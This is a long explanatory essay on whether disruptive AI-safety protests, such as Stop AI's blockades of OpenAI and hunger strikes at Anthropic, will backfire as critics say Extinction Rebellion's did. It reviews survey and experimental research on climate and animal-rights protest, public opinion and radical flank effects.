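# Will disruptive AI protest backfire? The Extinction Rebellion analogy and the replies

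## The objection and the protests it is aimed at

Since 2023, people who believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, have protested outside the offices of the companies building it. Most hold lawful rallies. A smaller number use disruptive protest, meaning nonviolent action that deliberately obstructs a target or the public, such as a blockade or a roadblock, and that may or may not break the law. Some critics of these blockades also want AI development slowed or stopped. They point to Extinction Rebellion (XR), a British climate movement that became famous for mass civil disobedience, or open, nonviolent lawbreaking for a political cause, usually with acceptance of arrest. They argue that XR's tactics alienated the public and that AI protesters who copy them will damage AI-safety advocacy in the same way. Defenders answer that a movement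 can be unpopular and still get results. Researchers have studied climate and animal-rights protest closely enough to test some of the causal claims on both sides.

### The argument in four premises

In October 2024 Stop AI, a small group from the San Francisco Bay Area, announced that it would barricade an office of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. One critic replied online that after protests in 2023 and now a barricade, they already expected somebody to throw soup at a human-made painting in 2025 while shouting about AI. The critic said such tactics made the cause look "low-status, unintelligent, lazy, and uninformed", and that nobody in Silicon Valley would want to associate with it.

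The soup alludes to Just Stop Oil, a later British climate group whose activists threw soup over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* at the National Gallery, as Index on Censorship reported. Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion are separate organisations, but people often confuse them, and Roger Hallam co-founded both. Much of the research on disruptive climate protest concerns Just Stop Oil. As for the forecast, AI protesters in 2025 used a chain and padlock, and later went on hunger strike.

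Spelled out, the objection has four premises:

1. XR-style disruption made people dislike the protesters.
2. The dislike spread to the cause.
3. The dislike spread to moderate groups, meaning organisations with the same broad cause as the radicals but more conventional tactics or demands.
4. AI protest is similar enough to climate protest for the same to happen.

Disruptive protest can hurt the protesters' reputation, support for their cause, or support for moderate groups, and it can hurt one without hurting the others. Critics often infer damage to the cause directly from dislike of the protesters. But a commuter who misses a shift because of a roadblock may despise the protesters, support the same climate laws as before, and think better of a charity that only sends her petitions.

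For that reason, "backfire" here means an overall loss to the cause, such as lower public support or a lower chance of the desired policy. Dislike of the protesters alone does not count. The radical flank effect is the effect that a movement's more radical group has on its moderate groups. It is positive if the moderates gain support and negative if they lose it.

The critic of October 2024 was also worried about how people who work in Silicon Valley would react. They are a small part of the public, so surveys of the general population cannot show whether an engineer at an AI company has stopped returning a campaigner's calls. The version of the objection based on XR is mostly about ordinary voters, so evidence against one version may not refute the other.

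Another complaint about the same barricade concerned Stop AI's press release more than its tactics. In the release, the group put the probability that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can) would cause human extinction at more than 99%. A reader who thought the release would hurt the group's cause pointed out that only a fringe of those worried about AI risk believe such a figure, and expected the public to dismiss the group as cranks. One of Stop AI's organisers broadly accepted the criticism of the text but defended the number at length. When the public hears about a blockade and a claim like that together and reacts badly, it is hard to tell which caused the reaction.

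### Extinction Rebellion

Hallam, Gail Bradbrook and other activists founded XR in Britain in 2018. They demanded that the government tell the truth about the climate emergency, cut net greenhouse-gas emissions to zero by 2025 and set up a citizens' assembly of randomly chosen members of the public to decide how. They thought that decades of petitions and marches had failed, and that the government would have to negotiate if enough people broke the law peacefully in the capital and let the police arrest them.

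Hallam has since set out his reasoning in a long series of talks, *Designing the Revolution*. When someone says they support the cause but cannot stand the methods, he takes it as approval, because he thinks only support for the cause matters. He also thinks unpopularity helps select recruits, since an action that most people dislike will still attract the few who are willing to do difficult things, and a movement of this kind needs them more than it needs passive supporters. In his account, the movement keeps growing if the authorities ignore the protesters, and grows faster if they over-react, because the public sympathizes with the protesters. Hallam and his critics therefore agree that disruption makes people dislike the protesters, but disagree about whether that dislike extends to the cause.

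In April 2019 Extinction Rebellion (XR) occupied bridges and junctions in central London for more than a week, and police arrested over a thousand people. Critics more often bring up 17 October 2019, when activists climbed onto trains in east London during the morning rush. At Canning Town station, angry commuters dragged one of them off the roof of a train. The target baffled many sympathisers because trains are one of the cleaner ways to get to work. Many XR members had opposed the plan beforehand.

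On 1 January 2023 XR announced, under the heading "We Quit", that it would temporarily move away from public disruption as its primary tactic and try to gather very large crowds instead. Critics can fairly take this as a sign that the organisers saw limits in their earlier tactics, but it is weak evidence of backfire because groups change tactics for several reasons. Just Stop Oil, for example, has also stopped its actions. Its official reason was that it had won its demand for no new oil and gas licences, but Index on Censorship found at the group's final demonstration that the imprisonment of key activists was a major concern.

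XR has continued to march. Extinction Rebellion UK's *Extinction Rebellion protesters take to the streets* (2026) describes a London demonstration that September where supporters banged pots and pans behind a giant casserole and demanded that the government publish its full National Security Assessment.

Much of the evidence on whether XR and its successors helped or hurt comes from Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies the effects of protest movements. Its founder, James Özden, writes in his forum profile that he worked in XR UK's strategy team and was director of strategy at Animal Rebellion, an animal-rights group that grew out of XR. His history is a reason to look harder at the Lab's study designs and the wording of its conclusions, but it doesn't show whether a given survey result is right.

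### Stop AI and PauseAI

The groups that campaign against AI development differ in their goals and tactics. In KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025), Matthew Hall, then Stop AI's interim leader, described the group as nonviolent and said it seeks a permanent global ban on developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its members block doors and accept arrest.

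PauseAI asks for a pause in the development of the most advanced systems until developers can show they are safe, and it does not allow its members to take illegal action. Only two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, according to its director, Joseph Miller, in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). By September 2026 the group was demonstrating at the gates of Downing Street, and tens of thousands of people had signed up within days.

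An objection to blockades therefore doesn't apply to what PauseAI does. PauseAI is relevant to the argument as one of the moderate groups that Stop AI's blockades might harm or help. Either effect will be hard to measure, as the surge in PauseAI's support shows. Foot attributed the surge to news stories about AI agents hacking companies and to warnings of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Anyone who wants to credit or blame a blockade for a change in opinion has to separate its effect from those of shocks this large.

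### Blockades, a trial and hunger strikes

Stop AI said its protesters blocked the road in front of one OpenAI office on 12 September 2024 and the entrance to another on 24 September and 21 October. Before the October action, the group announced that it would return to the gate after each arrest until a court held its members in custody. It also claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of artificial general intelligence by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. The organiser who had defended the 99% figure thought a barricade could be a nuisance to OpenAI and draw public attention, but that stopping AI would take many communities working together.

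The group planned to rely in court on the necessity defence, which excuses an illegal act if the person committed it to prevent a more serious harm. Two members, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, expected to argue it in January 2025, but the date was postponed. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley, became the first member to stand trial in San Francisco, for a later blockade.

That blockade took place on 22 February 2025. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) gives the prosecution's account. Protesters padlocked a chain to the front door of OpenAI's offices and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. When the protesters refused, the police cited them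 and cut the chain. The protesters obstructed people trying to use a company's door, a narrower group than the passengers at Canning Town.

Kaufmyn wanted the case to be about the danger from AI. In KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, she said there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years and that she was not afraid of jail. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity and had subpoenaed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to help establish the threat. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, the court quashed the subpoena before the trial. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and prominent AI researcher, testified as an expert witness.

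The San Francisco District Attorney announced on 9 June 2026 that the jury had nonetheless convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Mishaan later said that the judge had dismissed the business-interference count on First Amendment grounds. Neither the announcement nor that article mentions a ruling on necessity, so it is unclear whether the jury rejected that defence or never got to consider it.

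The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, but she had to serve only seven because each day inside counted as two. The court also imposed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She began her term on 14 August 2026. International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) called her the first person believed to have gone to jail for an anti-AI protest.

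Only about 20 Stop AI members came to the press conference on the morning Kaufmyn was due in court, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there that had answered the emailed press release. An action that hardly anyone hears about can do little to turn the public against a cause or to win it attention. Stop AI's one burst of national coverage came when Kirchner vanished in late 2025, after police warned that he might be a violent threat to OpenAI. By the time of the sentence, Kaufmyn and her fellow organisers had begun to take their protests to City Hall, reasoning that legislators are the ones who need to stop the companies.

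Other protesters have gone on hunger strike. In September 2025 Reichstadter began one outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and demanded a meeting with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He ended it after 30 days without a reply. In November 2026 Elliot Callender, aged 22, started another at the same building. According to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026), the demands are that Anthropic give up recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI), stop training and developing AI altogether, and put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported that Callender reached the tenth day on 2 December. A hunger strike on a pavement may look drastic, but it falls outside the definition of disruptive protest because it obstructs nobody.

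The objection covers office occupations and blockades, which became more frequent in 2026. On 10 August, students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before police removed 13 of them (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, a blockade at its headquarters ended in arrests (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). The crowd included AI researchers as well as local residents (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*).

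### Extinction Rebellion takes up AI

In Britain, XR and AI protest are directly linked, because one of XR's co-founders helped to set up Pull The Plug, a campaign group whose demands resemble XR's more than Stop AI's. In its *About Us*, the group calls itself non-violent and says it is not against AI as such. It wants the government to pay for citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, its call for a demonstration on 5 December 2026, invites people to join a climate, student or trade-union bloc and focuses on misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the environmental impact of data centres. Human extinction is not the group's main theme.

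XR organised that march jointly with Pull The Plug. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) says that hundreds of people walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and that the police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon. A Telugu-language report, *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం* (Kumar, 2026), gives the same route and organisers, and adds that marchers feared job losses and wider inequality. Two weeks earlier, PauseAI had drawn around 1,000 people to what it called its largest rally yet.

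So when XR itself took up AI, it held a march, the kind of protest it had turned to in 2023, and critics of blockades have no reason to object to those tactics. They may still object to XR's involvement, because people who remember the trains at Canning Town can now associate AI campaigners with XR directly, even though no one blocked a road.

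## Does disruptive protest turn people against the cause?

Surveys support the first premise, which neither side disputes. In a 2023 British survey, 68% of respondents disapproved of Just Stop Oil, although 83% called climate change very or fairly important, according to the University of Bristol's *New survey reveals British public generally think disruptive, non-violent protesters should not be imprisoned*. De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem (2025), in *Public Support for Pro-environment and Environment-Critical Movements*, described protests to 2,528 people in the Netherlands. Disruption generally lowered support for protesters, but farmers kept more support than climate activists who did the same things.

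It is harder to establish whether the dislike spreads to the cause. According to YouGov's *Most Britons*, 78% of the British public think that tactics such as blocking traffic or defacing public property hinder a cause, and 61% think they hinder it a lot. Even among people who had been on protests themselves, 60% thought so. But YouGov asked about the effect on a cause in general, so the answers are largely predictions about other people. Someone who backs a carbon tax as firmly as ever can still expect a roadblock to put her neighbours off. If enough people reason like this, 78% of the public can predict a backfire even if nobody's support for the cause falls.

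An American poll summarised by Climate Advocacy Lab came closer, because respondents reported how disruption affects their own support for climate action. Only 13% said it increased their support, while 27% of Democrats, 43% of independents and 69% of Republicans said it decreased theirs. These are still people's impressions of themselves. A Republican who never supported climate action can tick "decrease" to show that he dislikes the protesters. To find out whether support changes, researchers have to compare people who have seen a protest with similar people who have not, or survey the public before and after one.

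### The activist's dilemma

The best-known evidence for the objection comes from survey experiments, which randomly assign people to read different material and compare their answers. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six of these experiments, on movements that included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Participants supported a movement less when its members used tactics such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In five of the six studies they also supported its central cause less, which is premise 2.

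Feinberg and colleagues found that people judged the extreme actions immoral, which led them to feel less emotional connection to the movement, identify with it less and so support it less. Earlier research had found that such actions bring publicity and put pressure on institutions. The activist's dilemma is that tactics that win attention can also reduce support for the movement.

*Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, a working paper that preceded the article, gives an idea of the size of the effect. In its first experiment, people read about an invented animal-rights group called Free the Vulnerable, which held either a peaceful march, an extreme protest or a highly extreme one. Both extreme versions involved unlawful action, such as breaking into an animal-testing facility. Average support for the movement was 3.07 after the march and about 15% lower after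 either unlawful protest (2.60 for the extreme one and 2.62 for the highly extreme one). Identification with the movement fell at each step, from 2.70 to 2.48 to 2.28.

These scores would not trouble Roger Hallam, who thinks only approval of the cause matters. According to a 2022 article in Waging Nonviolence, activists likewise don't usually care how much people like them. When a PauseAI supporter relayed Hallam's argument online, a reader objected that people may approve of the cause less after a protest than before it, and quoted the animal-rights scores. The supporter answered that those scores measure support for a movement, not support for its cause or willingness to join it. He granted that the anti-Trump experiment showed some harm to the cause, but doubted that a result on such a polarising subject would apply to climate change or AI. That was a reasonable reply to the working paper,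 but it is a weaker one to the published article, given its results in five of six studies.

Özden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, makes a different objection. Everyone in these experiments reads about a protest, whether moderate or extreme, so both kinds get equal attention. Outside the laboratory, newspapers ignore most marches and cover most stunts, so a blockade that wins over a smaller share of readers might still win over more people in total. This helps the case for disruption only if reading about a blockade increases support for the cause, since a larger audience would make things worse if each reader came away slightly more hostile. The animal-rights experiment cannot show which effect reading has, because it compared protests with one another, without a control group that read about none.

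### Experiments on climate protest

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies* reports a French experiment that did include a control group. Researchers told a representative sample of 8,001 people about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Compared with the control group, people who read about the extreme actions were less supportive of the activist group and of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil-fuel companies, and less willing to join the climate movement. The drop was larger for more extreme actions. This is the clearest experimental support for premise 2 in climate protest, and Özden's point about audience size would count against the protesters in this case. However, an experiment this large can detect drops too small to change what a government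 does.

Other experiments have found that people can dislike disruptive protesters without turning against their cause. In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) tried to separate the effect of obstruction from the other differences between a march and a blockade. They gave 1,698 people in Germany an invented news report about a climate protest beside the transport ministry in Berlin. The protesters stood in a park in one version, blocked the street next to it in another, and in a third blocked the street while a driver tried to separate one of them from the group. On a scale from 1 to 11, average support for the protesters' actions was 8.0 for the park, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with the driver. Support for their demands hardly differed across the three versions.

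Joly and colleagues recruited through social media and a mailing list, and their sample was two-thirds male and further to the left than Germany as a whole. They found much the same pattern among centre-right voters and regular car users, so the skew may not matter much. A bigger worry is that 23% of the people who read about the park remembered a blockade. By then Germans had seen a lot of news about Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads, and a single short report may not have been enough to change their views. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about how all the earlier coverage had affected those views.

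Jarren Nylund and colleagues compared responses to a rally with placards and a blockade with spray paint, first among 178 Australian psychology students and then among 511 people in Britain. According to Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), participants in both studies considered the blockaders more immoral and supported their group less. But in the British study, people who read about the blockade ended up more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it than people who read about the rally. It made no difference whether the target was a fossil-fuel company's headquarters or a place where ordinary people shop. Nylund suggests that support for climate action may now be so widespread that annoyance with the activists doesn't reduce it.

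The results of these experiments may differ partly because the researchers defined the protesters' cause differently. Clara Vandeweerdt, a political scientist in Copenhagen, showed people news coverage of a Danish road blockade against new motorways and of an interrupted snooker match in Britain. According to the University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025), the coverage made climate change more prominent in people's minds but left their general concern about it unchanged. However, people who read about the Danish blockade became more likely to support new motorways. A survey with questions only about climate change in general would have missed this backlash against the protesters' specific demand. Vandeweerdt stresses that the gain in prominence was much larger than the backlash.

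### Before and after real protests

Experiments in which people read about a protest for a few minutes cannot reproduce weeks of blocked bridges. *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* (Kenward and Brick, 2024) provides the fullest evidence on Extinction Rebellion (XR) itself. It studied the April 2019 occupation of central London using a panel survey, which questions the same people more than once, starting with 832 respondents. The share who had heard of XR rose from 9% before the protests to 50% afterwards. Environmental concern also rose slightly, by 0.16 standard deviations. Average support for the disruption did not change significantly, but people's views of it became more divided.

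To see whether news of the protests could have caused such changes, Kenward and Brick also ran an experiment on 1,441 people in the first hours of the occupation. Participants saw a BBC clip, a Daily Mail article, a video made by XR or an unrelated video about Shakespeare's house. XR's video raised support for the disruption by 0.6 standard deviations, but intention to take part in activism by only 0.1. None of the material raised environmental concern on average. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm that XR caused the rise in the panel, and Kenward and Brick acknowledge two other possible causes, the school strikes and a David Attenborough documentary. They still think XR was mainly responsible, because in separate polling the share of people naming the environment among the country's top three issues rose from about 17% to about 27% as the occupation took place.

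*Do protests influence environmental attitudes?* (Kountouris and Williams, 2022) examined the same fortnight using a survey that happened to be under way. According to De Kleer and colleagues' summary, exposure to the protests increased support for pro-environmental behaviour and policy but made people less willing to pay more for greener products.

XR paid for Kenward and Brick's study, and Kenward took part in the protests he was evaluating, although Brick did not and the data are public. About a third of the panel also dropped out between the first and second surveys. The study's main limitation as evidence on the objection is that it ended before the train action at Canning Town. Kenward and Brick think that action probably damaged XR's popularity, and they note that the movement's growth slowed afterwards.

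Public opinion can also shift around the time of a protest for other reasons. Streyczek (2025), in *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support*, compared Germans interviewed in the two weeks before and after 29 Last Generation protests with people in areas that had none. He found no significant effect on support for the Green Party or on worry about the climate, but his estimates were imprecise. For climate worry, the data were consistent with anything from a fall of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 12. Environmental concern also rose a day or two before the protests, although the group usually did not advertise them in advance. Streyczek suspects that news stories were both raising public concern and prompting activists to protest. If so, a simple comparison of opinion before and after a protest may attribute to the protest a change that the news caused.

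Social Change Lab's three surveys from spring 2022 have this weakness, but they make a large backfire unlikely. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* describes how YouGov questioned about 2,000 people each time, before, during and after most of a wave of protests in which Just Stop Oil blockaded oil depots. By the end, 56% opposed the protests and 18% supported them. Yet support for the group's goals went from 4.61 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale, a change of 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.10). If support fell at all, it fell by very little. The share of people willing to take part in some form of climate activism rose from 8.7% to 11.3%, but the corresponding test was not statistically significant.

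The Russian invasion of Ukraine was crowding out other news that spring, and Google searches for Just Stop Oil peaked at 3% of XR's earlier high. The Lab ran its final survey on 19 April, shortly before the protests ended, so it could have missed a slower backlash.

In the one case that researchers followed for longer, there was a backlash at first, but it faded. In April 2023 activists from Animal Rising got onto the racecourse at the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race, and delayed the start. Social Change Lab surveyed 1,997 people beforehand and 1,720 afterwards, according to Faunalytics' *Effects Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*. Ostarek, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *Short and Long-Term Effects of Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* that the more people had heard about the protest, the worse their attitudes towards animals had become. Here dislike of the protest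 does seem to have spread to the cause, and the finding is more credible because Özden, a co-author, once worked for an animal-rights group.

According to Faunalytics' *The Long-Term Impact Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*, the link had disappeared six months later, even among people who had at first reacted strongly against the protest. A comparison of separate samples showed that attitudes towards animals had improved over the same period, but in Social Change Lab's *Short and long-term effects of disruptive animal rights protest*, the researchers warn that this improvement could have had other causes. The journal article nonetheless suggests that the early backfire might be a necessary setback on the way to progress. The data cannot show this, because nobody could observe how attitudes in Britain would have changed if the race had started on time. Even a temporary backlash could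 also harm a campaign whose bill comes to a vote before it fades.

### One hundred real news articles

Most experimenters write their own news reports or choose one or two real ones, so their results may depend on which reports they use. Kenward and Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, tried to avoid this. They collected every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protest from the two years to October 2025 and drew 100 at random, giving widely read articles a better chance of selection. Just Stop Oil dominates the sample, and many of the articles are about arrests and sentences. About 26 people read each article, and Kenward and Vandeweerdt compared these 2,573 readers with 649 people who had read nothing.

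In the preliminary results, the share of people naming the environment as one of the country's top problems rose "by 13%" from a baseline of 13%. Support for three environmental policies, such as ending the sale of new petrol and diesel cars by 2035, rose by 3% from a baseline of 47%. The share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5% from a baseline of 54%. Neither concern about climate change nor intentions to act changed measurably.

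Kenward and Vandeweerdt do not specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes. A relative rise of 13% would take salience from 13% to less than 15%. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, because the margin of error with groups of this size is about 3 points. Since they list the result as outside the margin of error, they must mean percentage points, so salience doubled from 13% to 26%. By the same reasoning, environmentalist identity fell from 54% to 49%.

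The finding on policy support is the least secure of the three. Support presumably rose from 47% to 50%, but a simple comparison of the two groups would have a margin of error of around 4 points. The rise can exceed the margin of error only if Kenward and Vandeweerdt used a more sensitive analysis, such as one that adjusted for differences between participants.

It is also the finding that Vandeweerdt and Kenward's verdict depends on. They discount salience because it fluctuates easily, and a person who has just read about a climate protest is bound to be thinking about the environment. She may also guess what the researchers are interested in and answer accordingly. The remaining effects are a small gain in policy support and a somewhat larger loss of environmentalist identity. Vandeweerdt and Kenward lean towards giving policy more weight and conclude that the protests probably did more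 good than harm. Of the twelve colleagues they asked, six leaned the same way, one thought identity mattered more and five thought the question too uncertain to judge.

A fall in environmentalist identity isn't a backfire by itself, but it could become one later, because people who see themselves as environmentalists are more likely to act like it, and in the trial those whose environmentalist identity weakened most gained least in policy support. Kenward and Vandeweerdt suspect that many respondents only meant that they were not like the environmentalists in the article. That reaction probably wouldn't do much harm to a campaign that needs voters to tolerate a petrol-car ban, but it might hurt one that needs thousands of new volunteers.

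All of these effects come from reading one article once. The trial cannot show whether repeated coverage would add to them or whether each would vanish before the next article appeared. Kenward and Vandeweerdt also point out that British attitudes became less pro-environmental over the same two years, so any benefit from the protests was too small to reverse the trend.

### From opinion to policy

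Campaigners want policy to change, and public opinion is only a proxy for that. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, therefore ask separately whether Just Stop Oil turned the public against its demands, turned the public against the movement, made policy worse or increased the repression of protest. They found that it had not turned the public against climate policy in general. But on its specific demand, a ban on new oil and gas licences, supporters outnumbered opponents in May 2023, opponents were ahead by July, and supporters were ahead again by February 2025.

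Berglund and colleagues attribute the swing to the Conservative government, which was arguing for new licences at the time. Only 17 of the 250 people in their small survey could describe Just Stop Oil's demand accurately, so few voters can have turned against the ban to spite the group. This argument is persuasive but incomplete. A minister called Labour, which opposed new licences, the political wing of Just Stop Oil, which he is unlikely to have done if the group had been popular. Politicians and newspapers also cited the group's actions to justify harsher laws against protest, a harm that surveys about the climate don't measure.

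Özden once estimated XR's effect on emissions directly, without going through public opinion. His median estimate was that XR avoided 16 tonnes of greenhouse gases for every pound it spent, 12 times his figure for the Clean Air Task Force, a well-regarded climate charity. His 90% interval for that ratio ran from 0.4 to 32, so he could not rule out that XR had done worse than the charity, and he was 60% confident in the estimate. One reader objected that he had described XR as popular when most of the public disliked it. Özden agreed that he should have written "fame", and said that the estimate relied mainly on XR's demand for net zero by 2025 and on the 200 to 300 local groups pressing councils to set targets. He had judged that XR deserved between 10% and 50% of the credit for those targets, a range that changes this part of its estimated impact fivefold.

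## Does a radical group harm the moderate ones?

Premise 3 is that a blockade could damage the organisations that lobby, petition and recruit for a cause, even if it leaves public support for that cause unchanged. A radical group can either help or harm moderate ones, which is known as the radical flank effect, and researchers have proposed a mechanism for each outcome.

If a radical group helps the moderate ones, it does so by contrast. A woman hears about a group that blocks motorways, then about another with similar aims that lobbies ministers. The lobbyists seem more reasonable to her than they would have alone, so she feels she has something in common with them and becomes more willing to support them.

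A radical group can also harm the moderates. If someone who reads about a roadblock thinks of everyone involved in the cause as climate activists, her annoyance at the roadblock can lower her opinion of the climate lobbyists too. Psychologists call this assimilation, or less formally, guilt by association. The outcome depends largely on whether people can tell the groups apart, so moderates have a reason to stress the difference and their opponents have a reason to blur it.

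### Donations to the civil rights movement

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in the 1980s. In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, he argued that militant Black groups had helped the mainstream organisations of the US civil rights movement, although many people believed they had set the movement back by provoking a white backlash.

Haines's main evidence was funding figures. According to Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, he collected data on what seven organisations received between 1952 and 1970 from outside supporters, such as churches, unions, foundations and the government. Outside income generally rose from 1957 for the moderate organisations, and generally fell after 1965 for the two most radical, the Congress of Racial Equality and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. Haines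 concluded that the radicals had made white donors more willing to fund the moderates. He also pointed out that the major civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965, passed during a racial crisis, met long-standing demands of moderate groups.

Morgan found the argument worth reading but imperfect. Of the income figures Haines needed, 46% were estimated or missing, and he had none for the Black Muslims or the Black Panthers, although both matter to his thesis. Even with complete figures, the cause would be uncertain, because donors may have given more for other reasons, such as the moderates' own victories. Groups also sometimes turn radical because a moderate rival is winning over their supporters, in which case the moderates' success comes before the radicalism.

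### Tactics or demands?

To get around this problem, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two survey experiments, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. Willer and Feinberg had also worked on the activist's dilemma experiments. In the new experiments, participants read about one group and then about a second, moderate one. The researchers varied the first group's tactics and demands separately, and described the moderate group in the same words every time.

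The first experiment, on animal rights, had 1,116 American participants. It involved a moderate group and another group that either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic, doused meat trucks with blood and entrails, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Average support for the moderate group was 5.01 on a seven-point scale when the other group was peaceful and 5.25 when it was radical. In the second experiment, on climate change, with 1,656 participants, the radical activists damaged fossil-fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderate group rose from 69 to 73 out of 100, and willingness to sign its petitions or attend its events rose from 49 to 53. Both gains in support were small, about 0.14 standard deviations. Participants also rated the moderate group's tactics as less radical when the other group was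 radical, as the contrast explanation predicts.

Radical demands affected views of the moderate group much less than radical tactics did. In the climate experiment, some participants read that the first group wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and others read that it wanted to end all fossil-fuel use within one year. The choice of demand had no significant effect on any rating of the moderate group. In the animal-rights experiment, a radical agenda made people identify more with the moderates but did not significantly raise support for them. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public takes actions more seriously than mission statements.

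They also acknowledge that their design favours contrast. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, under separate names, and nobody tried to persuade them that the groups were working together. One of their statistical models also showed some assimilation, though the contrast outweighed it.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a French experiment on climate protest, with a far larger sample than either American one, that found no evidence that reading about extreme actions increased support for a more moderate group. Because this does not show that support fell, the result weakens the defenders' reply to premise 3 more than it supports the premise. Jarren Nylund, whose British and Australian participants disliked blockaders, told Anthropocene that his team found no evidence of reduced support for the wider climate movement.

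### Just Stop Oil on the M25

The best-known test outside the laboratory took place in November 2022, when Just Stop Oil activists spent a week climbing onto gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and commissioned YouGov to survey 1,741 people on 4 November, three days before the blockades began, and 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November. The Lab published the results that December in *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ostarek and colleagues later published the study in *Nature Sustainability*.

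The moderate group in the study was Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity. Between the surveys, average support for it rose from 4.35 to 4.41 and identification with it from 3.98 to 4.06 (p = 0.03 for each). Both rose more among respondents whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased more. Each additional one-point increase in awareness was associated with an additional increase of 0.14 points in identification (standard error 0.05, p = 0.004) and 0.09 points in support (standard error 0.03, p = 0.007).

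Tracking changes in the same people is a strength of the study. In the discussion of *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss*, the Lab explained that after its polls that spring it had decided not to compare people by how familiar they were with Just Stop Oil, because it saw "a pretty clear bias" in who hears about the group. A lifelong environmentalist, for example, may know every green group and like most of them. In the M25 study she would have scored high both times, so she could not have created a link between the changes.

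But the method cannot rule out other explanations for the link that involve changes during those two weeks. COP27, the United Nations climate summit, ran from 6 to 18 November. Someone who followed it closely could have seen more news about Just Stop Oil and also been reminded that she likes Friends of the Earth, without one affecting the other. Or her interest in Friends of the Earth might have grown first and led her to read about the blockades. The low p-values make chance an unlikely explanation for the link, but they do not show what caused it.

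Social Change Lab's *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions* also asked about ending exploration for new fossil fuels, ending new oil and gas licences and paying for a national programme of home insulation. Average support for these policies rose from 4.28 to 4.49 on a seven-point scale (p < 0.001), a bigger rise than for Friends of the Earth. The Lab credited this mostly to COP27, because people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil had not become more supportive of the policies. If anything, the link was slightly negative (−0.05, p = 0.19). The Lab argued that if news of the summit also explained the link with Friends of the Earth, people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil should have become more supportive of climate policy too. This is a good reply but not a decisive one, since a week of climate news might make people feel warmer towards a familiar charity without changing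 their minds about oil licences.

Even if the link is entirely causal, it is small. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and each point of awareness went with 0.09 points of support for Friends of the Earth. That accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in support, or roughly a third. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), from a funder of disruptive groups, cites a rise from 50.4% to 53.7% as evidence of the radical flank effect and translates it into about two million new supporters. The blockades probably did not produce most of them. Rising awareness of Just Stop Oil was also not associated with greater willingness to donate, sign a petition or attend an event.

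### What the forum readers objected to

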